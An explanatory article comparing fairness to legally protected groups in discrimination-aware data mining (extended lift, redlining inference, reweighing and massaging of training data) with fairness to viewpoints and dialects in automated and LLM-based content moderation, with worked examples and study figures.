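# Fairness to Protected Groups and Fairness to Viewpoints: Discrimination-Aware Data Mining and Automated Content Moderation Compared

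## Background: two meanings of fairness in automated decisions

Discrimination-aware data mining is a field of computer science that began in 2008. Its researchers look for discrimination in records of past decisions, such as loans and job offers, and try to keep it out of the models that make new decisions. They use the legal meaning of discrimination, which concerns protected characteristics. These are attributes such as race, sex, religion or disability on which the law forbids unequal treatment in specified settings. Automated content moderation uses software to find posts that break an online platform's rules and to remove or restrict them. People ask for fairness there too, but they often mean fairness to viewpoints rather than to protected groups.

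In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) wrote that discrimination-aware data mining tries to secure fairness across individuals who share a legally protected characteristic. On a discussion platform, they expected the main practical problem to be keeping the place diverse, welcoming and lawful, and there an "equitable distribution of viewpoints" might matter more than how protected groups fare. A viewpoint is a position on a contested question that a post expresses, and it need not match any trait of the post's author. Binns and colleagues gave the example of a system that flags liberal comments more often than conservative ones. Such a system could be unfair to a viewpoint even if it treated men and women alike.

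They did not sharply separate the two meanings of fairness. They named the filtering of African American Vernacular English as a case where moderation directly affects a protected group, and they thought people in some demographic groups probably share norms about which speech is offensive. Their own experiment compared classifiers trained on men's and on women's labels, but they used gender mainly because the data were available, and they warned that it would rarely be the grouping a platform cared about most. Binns returned to the question in 2020, with more doubt about the whole comparison, in *Algorithmic content moderation*, written with Gorwa and Katzenbach. The three accepted that unequal blocking of protected groups' speech can be described in the terms of algorithmic fairness, but thought it might be misguided to force moderation into those terms, which often leave out wider structural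 harm.

### How a moderation classifier works

*SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022) divides moderation into three connected parts: guidelines on what is forbidden, methods for detecting breaches, and enforcement. Software is used mostly for detection, in two ways that Gorwa and colleagues distinguish. Matching uses a digital fingerprint to compare a new upload with a database of known forbidden material. Prediction assigns new content to a category such as spam or hate speech. Disputes about fairness mostly concern prediction, because comparison with known items cannot establish whether a new sentence is hateful.

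A moderation classifier is a model that makes such predictions by scoring posts for violations of a rule. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of building one. Policy staff write guidelines, and annotators use them to label a large sample of posts. A training program then adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit the labels, after which the model can score unlabelled posts.

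The 2017 paper by Binns and colleagues used about 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated by ten paid workers on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". The instructions defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make the reader leave the discussion. Binns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these ratings. The classifiers attach a weight to each of up to 10,000 words and word pairs, then combine the weights of those in a comment into one score. They therefore learn to flag whatever the workers found rude. Annotators also disagree with each other, as Palla and colleagues point out, and platforms revise their guidelines without relabelling old data, so a classifier may keep enforcing a rule that the platform has already changed.

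Someone must set a threshold before a score can be used to decide whether a post breaks a rule. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) counted a post as a violation if it scored above 0.5 on ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, and above 0.7 on Perspective API, a widely used Google scoring service that is now being withdrawn, when each was used. A lower threshold catches more posts that break the rule, but also more that do not. The platform may then delete the post, send it to a human reviewer, or take a milder step such as adding a warning label or reducing the post's reach. Gorwa and colleagues report that Facebook's model for terrorist content placed posts in a review queue by score and removed them without review only when the score was very high.

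By 2026 large language models had taken over a growing part of content moderation. Palla and colleagues use the term "policy-as-prompt" for the method, in which the platform puts its written policy into the model's instructions together with the post. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presented such a model, older classifiers have to infer the policy from labelled examples, while the new model reads the policy directly, so developers can revise a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes so much computation that it is hard to run on every post. It therefore first runs small, fast classifiers to select the posts that need closer review.

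Meta, the largest social media company, has moved quickly in this direction. It announced in March that more advanced AI would take on much of its enforcement, while people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts (Meta, 2026). The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Financial Times later reported that the models had already replaced half of all human review requests and that Meta planned to replace 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees have since complained that the systems miss nuance and take down acceptable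 posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Those figures are averages, so they don't show whose posts the remaining mistakes affect.

A written policy also does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt instructions are too unreliable to govern a system on their own, and that people should keep making the decisions for which someone must be accountable. Chance and Chang tested eight systems, four built for moderation, on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities also use among themselves with pride or affection. None reliably agreed with annotators from those communities. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their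 decisions.

The technology of content moderation has changed more than the mechanics that matter for fairness. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes a prompt that combines an instruction, a policy and a post. The model returns a probability that the post violates the policy, and the post counts as a violation if that probability reaches a threshold τ, which engineers tune on a separate set of labelled posts. The system still uses a score, a cut-off and a set of human labels that determines what counts as a mistake.

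### Errors, base rates and two criteria of equality

Write Y = 1 for a post that breaks the rule and Y = 0 for an acceptable one. Write R = 1 if the system removes the post and R = 0 if it leaves the post up. G is the group the post comes from, which may be a group of authors or a viewpoint. The terms are then:

- A false positive is an acceptable post wrongly flagged (here, removed). The false positive rate is P(R = 1 | Y = 0), the share of acceptable posts that the system removes.
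- A false negative is a violating post wrongly left up. The false negative rate is P(R = 0 | Y = 1).
- The base rate of a group g is the share of its posts that break the rule, P(Y = 1 | G = g).
- Independence, also called demographic parity, requires the same removal rate for each group: P(R = 1 | G = a) = P(R = 1 | G = b).
- Separation, also called equalized odds, requires the same removal rate for posts that are alike in whether they break the rule: P(R = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(R = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

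An invented example with 100 posts from each of two groups shows how the two criteria come apart.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 20 | 10 |
| Of these, removed | 16 | 8 |
| Acceptable posts | 80 | 90 |
| Of these, removed | 8 | 9 |
| All removed posts | 24 | 17 |

The system misses 20 percent of the violating posts in both groups and removes 10 percent of the acceptable posts in both, so it satisfies separation. It fails independence, since group A loses 24 posts and group B loses 17. The whole gap comes from the base rates, 20 percent against 10. If b is a group's base rate, its removal rate is

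(1 − FNR) × b + FPR × (1 − b),

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. When both groups share the same error rates, the difference between their removal rates is (1 − FNR − FPR) × (b_A − b_B), which here is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percentage points. That product is zero in only two cases. Either the base rates are equal, or 1 − FNR − FPR is zero, which describes a classifier that removes acceptable posts as readily as violating ones and is therefore useless.

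A platform that still wanted independence could raise group B's removals to 24 by taking down seven more of that group's posts. Only two of group B's violating posts are still up, so at least five of the seven would be acceptable, and the group's false positive rate would rise from 10 percent to about 16 percent. The platform could also remove fewer posts from group A, but some of the posts it no longer removed would be violating unless the classifier got better at telling that group's violating posts from its acceptable ones.

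### Where a post differs from a loan

These criteria come from work on decisions such as lending, and three features of lending do not carry over to moderation.

A loan decision is about a person, while a moderation decision is about an utterance. The same author can write one post that breaks a rule and fifty that do not, and can change sides on a political question between them. Measures of fairness in moderation therefore depend on whether one counts posts or people. If a few prolific authors write most of a group's violating posts, the group's removal rate per post may be high even though most of its members have never had a post removed. A classifier can also remove too much of the content a group produces or too little of the abuse aimed at it. A wrongly granted loan mainly harms the lender, but an abusive post wrongly left up harms the people it attacks, so false negatives can be discriminatory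 just as false positives can. Moderation can still depend on who the author is. Whether a slur is an insult often depends on who is speaking, and the sample prompt that Liu and colleagues print includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts.

A researcher who studies lending can take protected characteristics such as race, sex and religion from the statute, but there is no such list of viewpoints, so a researcher who studies those has to define the groups first. Binns and colleagues expected that such groups would seldom be well defined or self-declared, and suggested that platforms might find them by clustering users or by looking at behaviour. The choice of groups can change the result. Removals that look even between liberals and conservatives may look uneven when the same posts are sorted by their stance on vaccines or on a foreign war. Binns and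 colleagues also wrote that there is no formula for how far a classifier must reflect different viewpoints before it counts as fair. They doubted that ordinary platforms hold enough data about their commenters and annotators to apply a strict definition of fairness, which would make even a legal list of groups less useful in practice.

A lender who grants a loan eventually learns whether the borrower repays it, but no later event shows whether a comment was offensive. The lender's evidence is incomplete, since nobody learns how rejected applicants would have behaved, but whether a borrower repaid doesn't depend on the lender's opinion. Whether a comment is offensive remains a judgement. Liu and colleagues write that moderation has no "safety compiler" to check decisions as a compiler checks code. In the workflow they describe, policy makers define the standard by labelling a few hundred examples,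 and expert reviewers then train for about two months to reproduce it. A false positive in such a system is content flagged as a violation that the policy makers would have judged acceptable.

Binns and colleagues propose treating each norm of offence as its own set of correct answers and measuring a classifier against each, so one classifier can have several false positive rates. The posts that Chance and Chang used came with separate answers from at least five annotators from the community concerned, but no official verdict, so the two researchers had to combine the answers before they could call any system right or wrong. Checking independence requires knowing only which posts a platform removed and how to sort posts into groups. Checking separation, or even stating a base rate, also requires deciding which posts really broke the rule, and people who dispute the labels will dispute the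 result. Gorwa and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly accurate classifier of toxic speech would affect groups unequally, because it has to favour some definitions of offence over others.

People disagree about what makes moderation fair. Some want it to protect the groups named in law, both from wrongful removal of their speech and from abuse aimed at them. Others want outcomes balanced across viewpoints, so that no side of a contested question loses far more of its posts than another. Still others think a platform should apply one rule to everybody and accept whatever removal rates result. A fourth view is that each community's own norms of offence should set the standard, even if the same sentence is then allowed in one community and forbidden in another.

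## Protecting groups named in law: how discrimination-aware data mining works

A bank that wants software to judge loan applications usually gives a training program thousands of past applications and the decisions made on them. The program looks for patterns that would reproduce those decisions. If loan officers once turned people away out of prejudice, the program will find that pattern too. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) founded the field on this observation in *Discrimination aware data mining*, and warned that rules extracted from data can be discriminatory in the legal sense when used to grant credit or benefits.

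Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, three computer scientists at the University of Pisa, gave a fuller account in their 2010 paper *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, using the example of pregnant women. If employers have habitually kept pregnant women out of certain jobs, their records will show a strong link between pregnancy and rejection, and a model trained on those records will learn this habit as a general rule. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the rule may be buried so deep in the model that nobody notices it.

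Pedreschi and colleagues showed that deleting a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, before training is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other attributes can carry the same information. A postcode can stand in for race if most people who live there belong to one ethnic group. When a lender refuses loans to a whole neighbourhood of this kind, Americans call it redlining.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured how much deleting the sensitive attribute reduces discrimination. They trained decision trees, models that sort cases through a series of tests, on four datasets, both with and without that attribute. They then compared how often the models gave the favourable outcome to the advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

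| Dataset | Gap with the attribute (percentage points) | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| US census, income | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| US communities, violent crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census, occupation | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Deletion removed about half the gap in the Dutch data and very little elsewhere. In the American income data the gap even grew slightly.

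### What the law supplies

US federal law, as Ruggieri and colleagues summarise it, forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, nationality, sex, marital status, age and pregnancy, but only in certain settings. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, the Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and other statutes cover hiring and pay. In the European Union the rules also depend on who is acting, and different legal instruments apply to states, employers, and suppliers of goods and services (Berendt and Preibusch, 2014, *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining*).

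The law also separates direct from indirect discrimination. A lender discriminates directly when it bases a decision on the protected characteristic, such as by refusing women. It discriminates indirectly when it relies on a feature that looks neutral but puts a similar burden on the protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Redlining by postcode is the standard example. American lawyers usually call indirect discrimination "disparate impact". Australia's Sex Discrimination Act forbids treating someone worse because of a "characteristic that appertains generally to persons of the sex", and Kamiran and Calders conclude that an employer who merely deletes the sex column from its data may still break the Act.

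A gap between groups is not necessarily unlawful. EU law, on Berendt and Preibusch's account, allows different treatment when two people's situations are not comparable, as with maternity protection, or when the treatment serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means, as with a shelter for abused women. Courts and legislators can change which differences are allowed. European insurers could once charge men and women different premiums if their statistics supported it. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that this exemption had to end by December 2012, even though male drivers did have more accidents, as Kamiran and Calders note.

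Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision maker judges an individual by the average of a group. Ruggieri and colleagues observe that this can be profitable and still illegal. A bank does this when it refuses a reliable applicant because similar people defaulted. Judging each post by its own content is not statistical discrimination, even if one group loses more posts. But moderation becomes more like the bank's decision when a classifier treats a group's ordinary vocabulary as a sign of abuse.

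Federal enforcement against indirect discrimination in the United States shrank in 2026. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims, as other agencies had. One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has also removed or narrowed three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over that change on October 29, according to a press release from one of the organisations representing them, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. An auditor can still detect indirect discrimination in a lender's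 records, but these agencies are no longer likely to act on it.

### Finding discrimination in past decisions

The method from Pisa searches decision records for situations in which a protected group did unusually badly. Each record consists of items, each of which is one attribute with one value, such as "city = New York". An itemset is any collection of items. The analyst first marks some itemsets as potentially discriminatory. A marked itemset can be a single item, such as "sex = female", but Ruggieri and colleagues also wanted to include combinations, because people may suffer for a combination of traits when neither trait alone would harm them. If two itemsets are marked, their combination is marked too.

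The program then extracts classification rules of the form A, B → C. A is a potentially discriminatory itemset, B is the context, which contains the remaining items, and C is the decision. Two numbers describe each rule:

- Support is the share of all records that contain A, B and C together.
- Confidence is the share of the records containing A and B that also contain C, or P(C | A, B).

A high confidence proves little by itself, since everyone in the same context may have fared equally badly. The program therefore divides it by the confidence of the same rule without A:

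extended lift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

Suppose 25 percent of people in New York City have a bad credit rating, but 75 percent of Black people there do. The context B is living in New York, and A is being Black. The extended lift is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which means Black New Yorkers are three times as likely to have a bad rating as New Yorkers in general.

The analyst compares this figure with a threshold, α. A rule is α-protective if its extended lift is below α, and α-discriminatory otherwise. With α set at 3, the New York rule is α-discriminatory. Ruggieri and colleagues describe α as the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination, but they leave the analyst to choose its value.

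The program has to check many contexts because discrimination can affect a small part of the data without showing up in the totals. A bank may treat men and women alike overall and still make it very hard for older women to get a car loan. An auditor who already suspects this can test for it with ordinary statistics, but the program can find it without a prior suspicion by checking every combination of items that occurs often enough.

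Extended lift has an upper limit that depends on the context, which makes it awkward to use one α everywhere. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the lift cannot exceed 1 / conf(B → C). The highest possible lift is 4 if a quarter of the people in a context get bad ratings, and 2 if half of them do. In the second case, an α of 3 would never flag anything, even if every member of the protected group had a bad rating.

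The measure also uses only data on decisions. A lift of 1 means that a group receives a decision as often as everybody else in its context, which is the independence criterion applied to one context at a time. The method doesn't test separation, because it doesn't use data on who would have repaid. The calculation also doesn't depend on why an itemset is on the list. A platform could replace A with "conservative" and C with "post removed" and calculate lift in the same way. When A is race and C is a refused loan, a high number is evidence of something unlawful because a statute names race. The formula can't determine whether political opinion belongs on such a list.

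### The redlining inference

Many lenders do not record race, so nobody can compute the lift for Black applicants directly. Ruggieri and colleagues showed that an auditor can sometimes use outside knowledge to work out a minimum for it. In their example, the records contain the rule that 95 percent of people from a New York neighbourhood with the postcode 10451 have a bad credit rating. An auditor cannot tell from that rule alone whether it is discriminatory. The outside knowledge comes from the census, which shows that 80 percent of the people in the neighbourhood are Black.

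Imagine 100 people from this neighbourhood. Ninety-five have bad ratings, five have good ones, and 80 are Black. Even if all five of the people with good ratings are Black, the other 75 Black residents have bad ratings, and 75 out of 80 is 93.75 percent. In general form, the share is at least

1 − 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.9375.

Dividing by the city-wide rate gives 0.9375 / 0.25 = 3.75. The burden on Black residents of the neighbourhood is therefore at least 3.75 times the average, and the auditor has shown this without knowing any applicant's race.

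The result depends on the census figure also holding for the people in the bank's records, who may differ from the residents as a whole. It also covers only Black people in that neighbourhood. A claim about Black New Yorkers in general needs one more fact, the share of them who live there. Call the neighbourhood D and the protected group A. Let γ be the share of people in D with bad ratings, β₂ the share of people in D who belong to A, and β₁ the share of A who are in D. At least β₂ + γ − 1 of the people in D both belong to A and have bad ratings, because the two shares must overlap by that much. Since D is β₁ / β₂ times the size of A, the share of A with bad ratings is at least

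(β₁ / β₂) × (β₂ + γ − 1).

Ruggieri and colleagues checked the formula on real records from which they had removed the sensitive items. In one narrow context, 16.7 percent of young people had bad ratings, compared with 2.7 percent of everybody. They assumed it was known that 95 percent of those young people were women who were not single, and that 70 percent of such women were young. Under these assumptions, the formula shows that at least 8.6 percent of the women had bad ratings, or 3.19 times the average. The true ratio was 3.37. But when they lowered the 95 percent to 90, the formula's minimum ratio fell to 1.93.

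The formula yields nothing unless β₂ and γ add up to more than 1. For example, if half the people in a neighbourhood are Black and half have bad ratings, it is possible that none of the Black residents have bad ratings. The inference works best where segregation and refusal are both nearly total, and an auditor looking for milder indirect discrimination will usually need data on the group itself.

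### What the German credit records showed

The main test used the German credit dataset, which holds records of 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit ratings. Ruggieri and colleagues marked four groups as possible targets of discrimination: women who were not single, people over about 52, unemployed or unskilled non-residents, and foreign workers. With a minimum support of 1 percent, or ten customers, the program found 1.45 million rules that involved at least one of these groups.

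Some of the disparities were mild. Among customers with unknown savings, 27 percent of non-single women had a bad rating, compared with 17.8 percent overall, a ratio (or extended lift) of 1.52. Other disparities looked severe but involved few people. All three older non-single women who wanted a loan for a used car had bad ratings, about six times the average rate for such loans. Among 18 customers with large savings and one to four years in their jobs, only two had bad ratings. Both were older people, and the extended lift for that group was 9.

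The result can also depend on which outcome one counts. Among customers who wanted a used car and had no checking account, 96.3 percent had good ratings, compared with 84.6 percent of the non-single women among them. The lift is 0.88, which looks harmless. For bad ratings, the figures are 3.7 and 15.4 percent, a lift of more than 4. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore defined strong α-protection, which requires the lifts for both outcomes to stay below α.

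After they removed the protected items, the program could still use background knowledge to infer 390 rules with a burden of at least 4. This test was easier than a real audit, because the background knowledge was exact, came from the original dataset, and included millions of facts. They expected a real auditor to have a few thousand. When the facts combined no more than three items, the program's best result was two rules with a burden of 2.45.

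A search through millions of rules will find some extreme ones by chance, especially among groups of two or three people. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) therefore added tests of statistical significance, which courts also usually expect.

The dataset itself had worse problems. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that its documentation was wrong and that nobody can recover the applicants' sex from it, because one variable mixes sex with marital status. The results about women are therefore not evidence about women. The code for foreign workers was also reversed, so a rule that seemed to show them with twice the average rate of bad ratings in fact describes Germans. A corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), adds that the data date from 1973 to 1975 and contain a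 far higher share of bad credits than the bank really had. It also describes the data as a sample of actual credits, which suggests that they record how loans turned out, not whom the bank refused.

None of this affects the method's arithmetic, but it means the best-known demonstration provides little evidence about discrimination in German banking. Researchers still use the old version of the data. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), for example, uses the same unreliable variable to identify applicants as male or female.

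### Training a model that does not repeat the pattern

Finding discrimination in old records doesn't stop a new model from learning it. Researchers can try to prevent this by changing the training data, the training program or the finished model. Kamiran and Calders changed the data so that any ordinary training program could use it. They measured discrimination as the favoured group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the disadvantaged group's rate, a difference that must be zero to satisfy independence.

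Their small example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women got the job, a gap of 40 percentage points (80% versus 40%). They compared four ways of dealing with such a gap.

Suppression means deleting the sensitive attribute and the attributes most closely correlated with it. Deleting more of them narrows the gap but also removes information the model needs for accurate predictions.

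Massaging changes some of the outcomes in the training data. The number of pairs to change is the gap times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total number of applicants, which here is 0.40 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. A preliminary model scores every applicant to find the borderline cases. Massaging then changes the rejected woman with the highest score, 40 percent, to accepted, and the accepted man with the lowest, 69 percent, to rejected. In the changed data, three of the five men and three of the five women are accepted, and the total number accepted is still six.

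Reweighing leaves the outcomes unchanged but gives records different weights. Each record's weight is the expected share of records with that sex and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Half the applicants are women and 60 percent of all applicants succeeded, so successful women would be expected to make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the records. They make up only 20 percent, so each gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for successful men and 2 for the rejected man. After weighting, the two successful women count as three and the three rejected women as two. The weighted totals for men are the same, which removes the gap in success rates.

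Resampling does the same job when the training program cannot handle weights, by duplicating some records and dropping others. One version, called preferential sampling, duplicates or drops borderline records first.

Kamiran and Calders tried these methods on US census data about 48,842 people, predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree trained on the original data predicted high incomes for men 16.48 percentage points more often than for women. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.32 points, and accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. With a model that classifies each person by the most similar cases, the gap fell from 17.93 points to 0.11.

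They also proved that narrowing the gap always makes a perfectly accurate model less accurate. With two groups of equal size and a fixed number of favourable outcomes, each point taken off the gap lowers accuracy by half a point. In the job example, closing a gap of 40 points meant changing two outcomes out of ten, or 20%. Models that produce scores can lose less accuracy at first, because the borderline predictions they change are the most likely to have been wrong anyway.

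A loss of accuracy means different things depending on the labels. In the census data, the label is a person's actual income, so lower accuracy means more mistakes about income. In a hiring record, the label is an employer's past decision, and if the employer was prejudiced, a model whose predictions match those decisions less often may be better. Kamiran and Calders admit that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they kept it as a goal because they would otherwise have had to guess which labels were wrong.

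They also thought their own criterion was often too strict. If a car insurer charges more for a history of accidents, more men than women will pay the higher price. They considered this acceptable because the accident record explains the difference. Somebody then has to decide which explanations are legitimate, as courts do when they ask whether a rule serves a proper aim.

### Groups that are not on the list

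Berendt and Preibusch accept that methods which block forbidden patterns are useful, but argue that a fixed list of features is not enough. Their main example is mothers. Open discrimination against women at work seems to have declined, while mothers increasingly seem to face it. Parenthood is a poor indicator of sex, so a check for features that stand in for sex would probably miss the problem. Someone first has to notice it and create a new category, "mother", which takes judgement as well as data. A lack of job experience may carry the same statistical risk as motherhood, but few people would consider it unjust to reject an applicant for that reason.

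The objection counts most against methods that equalise outcomes for a single attribute. Kamiran and Calders say that combinations such as sex and ethnicity make their problem harder, because Black women may do badly while white women do well. The objection applies less to the search method developed in Pisa, which can take "has children" as the context and "female" as the protected item, and so compare mothers with all parents. But it can do this only if someone has recorded parenthood and listed sex as protected.

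Berendt and Preibusch propose an alternative called exploratory discrimination-aware data mining, in which the software flags suspicious patterns for people to examine instead of suppressing them. They tested it on 215 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some played bank clerks deciding whether to grant loans, and others played staff at an anti-discrimination agency judging whether the bank was likely to grant them. Everyone saw descriptions of applicants with statistical rules for and against each loan, and was told not to discriminate by age, nationality, gender or marital status. One version of the software showed all the rules, another left out those that used a forbidden attribute, and a third showed all the rules but marked the forbidden ones in red.

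Participants made more correct decisions with either discrimination-aware version than with the plain one. This is partly a result of the design, because people who never saw the forbidden rules only had to add up the rest, while users of the plain version had to spot the forbidden rules and ignore them.

The reasons participants gave are more informative. Those playing bank clerks gave the most accurate and least discriminatory reasons when the software hid the forbidden rules. Those at the agency were best at identifying the factors behind a decision when the software highlighted them. However, the agency result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Highlighting clearly beat the plain version, but its advantage over hiding had a p-value of 0.02, which missed the 0.01 threshold Berendt and Preibusch used elsewhere.

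Between 3 and 14 percent of the clerks who used the version with hidden rules still named at least one forbidden attribute as a reason. Some participants' comments suggest that they noticed discrimination only when an attribute counted against an applicant, and saw nothing wrong when it counted in someone's favour.

The participants were not loan officers, the software was fictitious, and the rule against discrimination had none of the exceptions found in real law. The study is therefore better evidence of how people read such displays than of how a bank would behave. It does support giving different information to decision-makers and the people who check them. Berendt and Preibusch point out that leaving an attribute out of the data may make decisions fairer, but that monitors may be unable to find indirect discrimination if they cannot see the attribute either.

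## Protected groups in moderation: dialect, identity words and targets of abuse

Platforms rarely record their users' race or religion, so auditors of content moderation usually lack the attribute that a bank's auditor would ask for first. There is still a strong case for judging moderation first by its effect on protected groups. Platforms ban hate speech because some people attack others for their race, religion or sex. A system that removes posts by the people under attack and leaves the attacks up defeats the purpose of the ban. Anyone can recognize this failure without deciding how much room each political opinion deserves.

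Both errors can harm the same people. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) warned in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that a classifier may punish victims of abuse when it mistakes a minority's speech for abuse, and that nobody acts against the perpetrators when it misses abuse against that minority. Missed abuse can lead to deaths, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a Facebook-commissioned assessment, which found that before 2018 the company had done too little to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

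Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongly flagging dialect and missing abuse share a cause: systems judge a message by its words rather than by what it does. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software. All three concede that the evidence on the two errors comes largely from different populations, since research on wrongly flagged dialects mostly concerns English, while research on missed abuse mostly concerns languages with little training data. They tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, and in one system the most over-flagged language was also the most under-protected. A shared cause is plausible but has little direct support so far.

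Moderation can affect a group when its members write a post, when the post mentions them, or when it attacks them. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, separate bias that depends on the groups a text names from bias that depends on who wrote it. A single post can involve all three, as when a Muslim woman quotes an insult someone sent her, but auditors need different data to detect each kind of error.

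### Posts written in African American English

The best-known evidence about authors dates from 2019 and concerns African American English, a variety of English that is common among African Americans, although not all of them use it and some other people do. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five sets of tweets that annotators had labelled for hate speech, harassment and similar offences. They then ran the classifiers on tweets from a separate collection, whose makers had estimated dialect with a model that linked words to populations, trained on tweet locations matched with census data. They kept 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones, from users whose language fell mostly into one category.

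In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave black-aligned tweets the negative label significantly more often than white-aligned tweets. One classifier marked 17.3 percent of black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of white-aligned tweets. Another marked 17.8 percent of black-aligned tweets as abusive, compared with 8.0 percent of white-aligned tweets. Because nobody had checked which tweets were really abusive, the comparisons could only test whether the labels were independent of the group.

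Part of the gap came from vocabulary. The n-word, in the spelling that ends in "-a", appeared fifteen times as often in the black-aligned tweets, and African Americans typically use that spelling innocuously. Among tweets that contained it, the first classifier's gap for "offensive" narrowed to 41.8 percent of black-aligned tweets against 34.7 percent of white-aligned ones. The classifier labeled more of the white-aligned tweets with the word as hate speech, at 64.5 against 57.8 percent.

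Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured false positives, so their test is closer to separation. They trained neural networks on two labelled datasets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, and compared the networks' output with annotators' labels on held-back tweets. The first network wrongly marked 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of the white-aligned ones. The second wrongly marked 26.0 and 4.5 percent as abusive. The second network also classified as normal 30.5 percent of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2 percent of those in African American English.

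Sap and colleagues traced much of this to the labels. In the first dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". They then asked paid workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers given no further information said that 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1 percent among workers who saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1 percent among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Annotators' own beliefs about race also affect how they rate the dialect, according to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021).

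These figures come from small, older networks, and their error rates cannot be carried over to a moderation model of 2026. Newer tests still find that a speaker's background can change a model's decision. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added explicit and implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and counted how often language models changed their decision about whether a text was hateful. The rate varied between ethnicities, and larger models changed their decisions less often. This matters for prompts like the one from Meta's researchers, which includes the account's name and biography along with the post.

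A related weakness appears in reward models, which score possible answers while a developer trains a chatbot. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences less often on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream white English, by 4 percent on average. Reward models do not moderate posts, so this is only indirect evidence about moderation.

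### Harmless sentences with identity words

A toxicity classifier can also give a harmless sentence a high score because of the group it names. An early classifier at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, did this with "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traces the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. "Muslim" was twice as common in toxic comments as overall.

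The test comments were 9.6 percent toxic. If the training comments had the same share, then the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was about

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58.

The classifier had therefore learned a real pattern in its data, but that pattern reflected how people had used the word on those pages and led to wrong judgments about everyone who used it differently.

Dixon and colleagues addressed this by adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected words, enough to bring the share of toxic texts among those containing each word into line with the share in the whole dataset. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they also trained a model with 4,620 random passages. They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity words into the same templates.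 They measured how far each word's false positive rate was from the overall rate and added up these distances. The total fell by 29 percent with the chosen passages and rose by 5 percent with the random ones.

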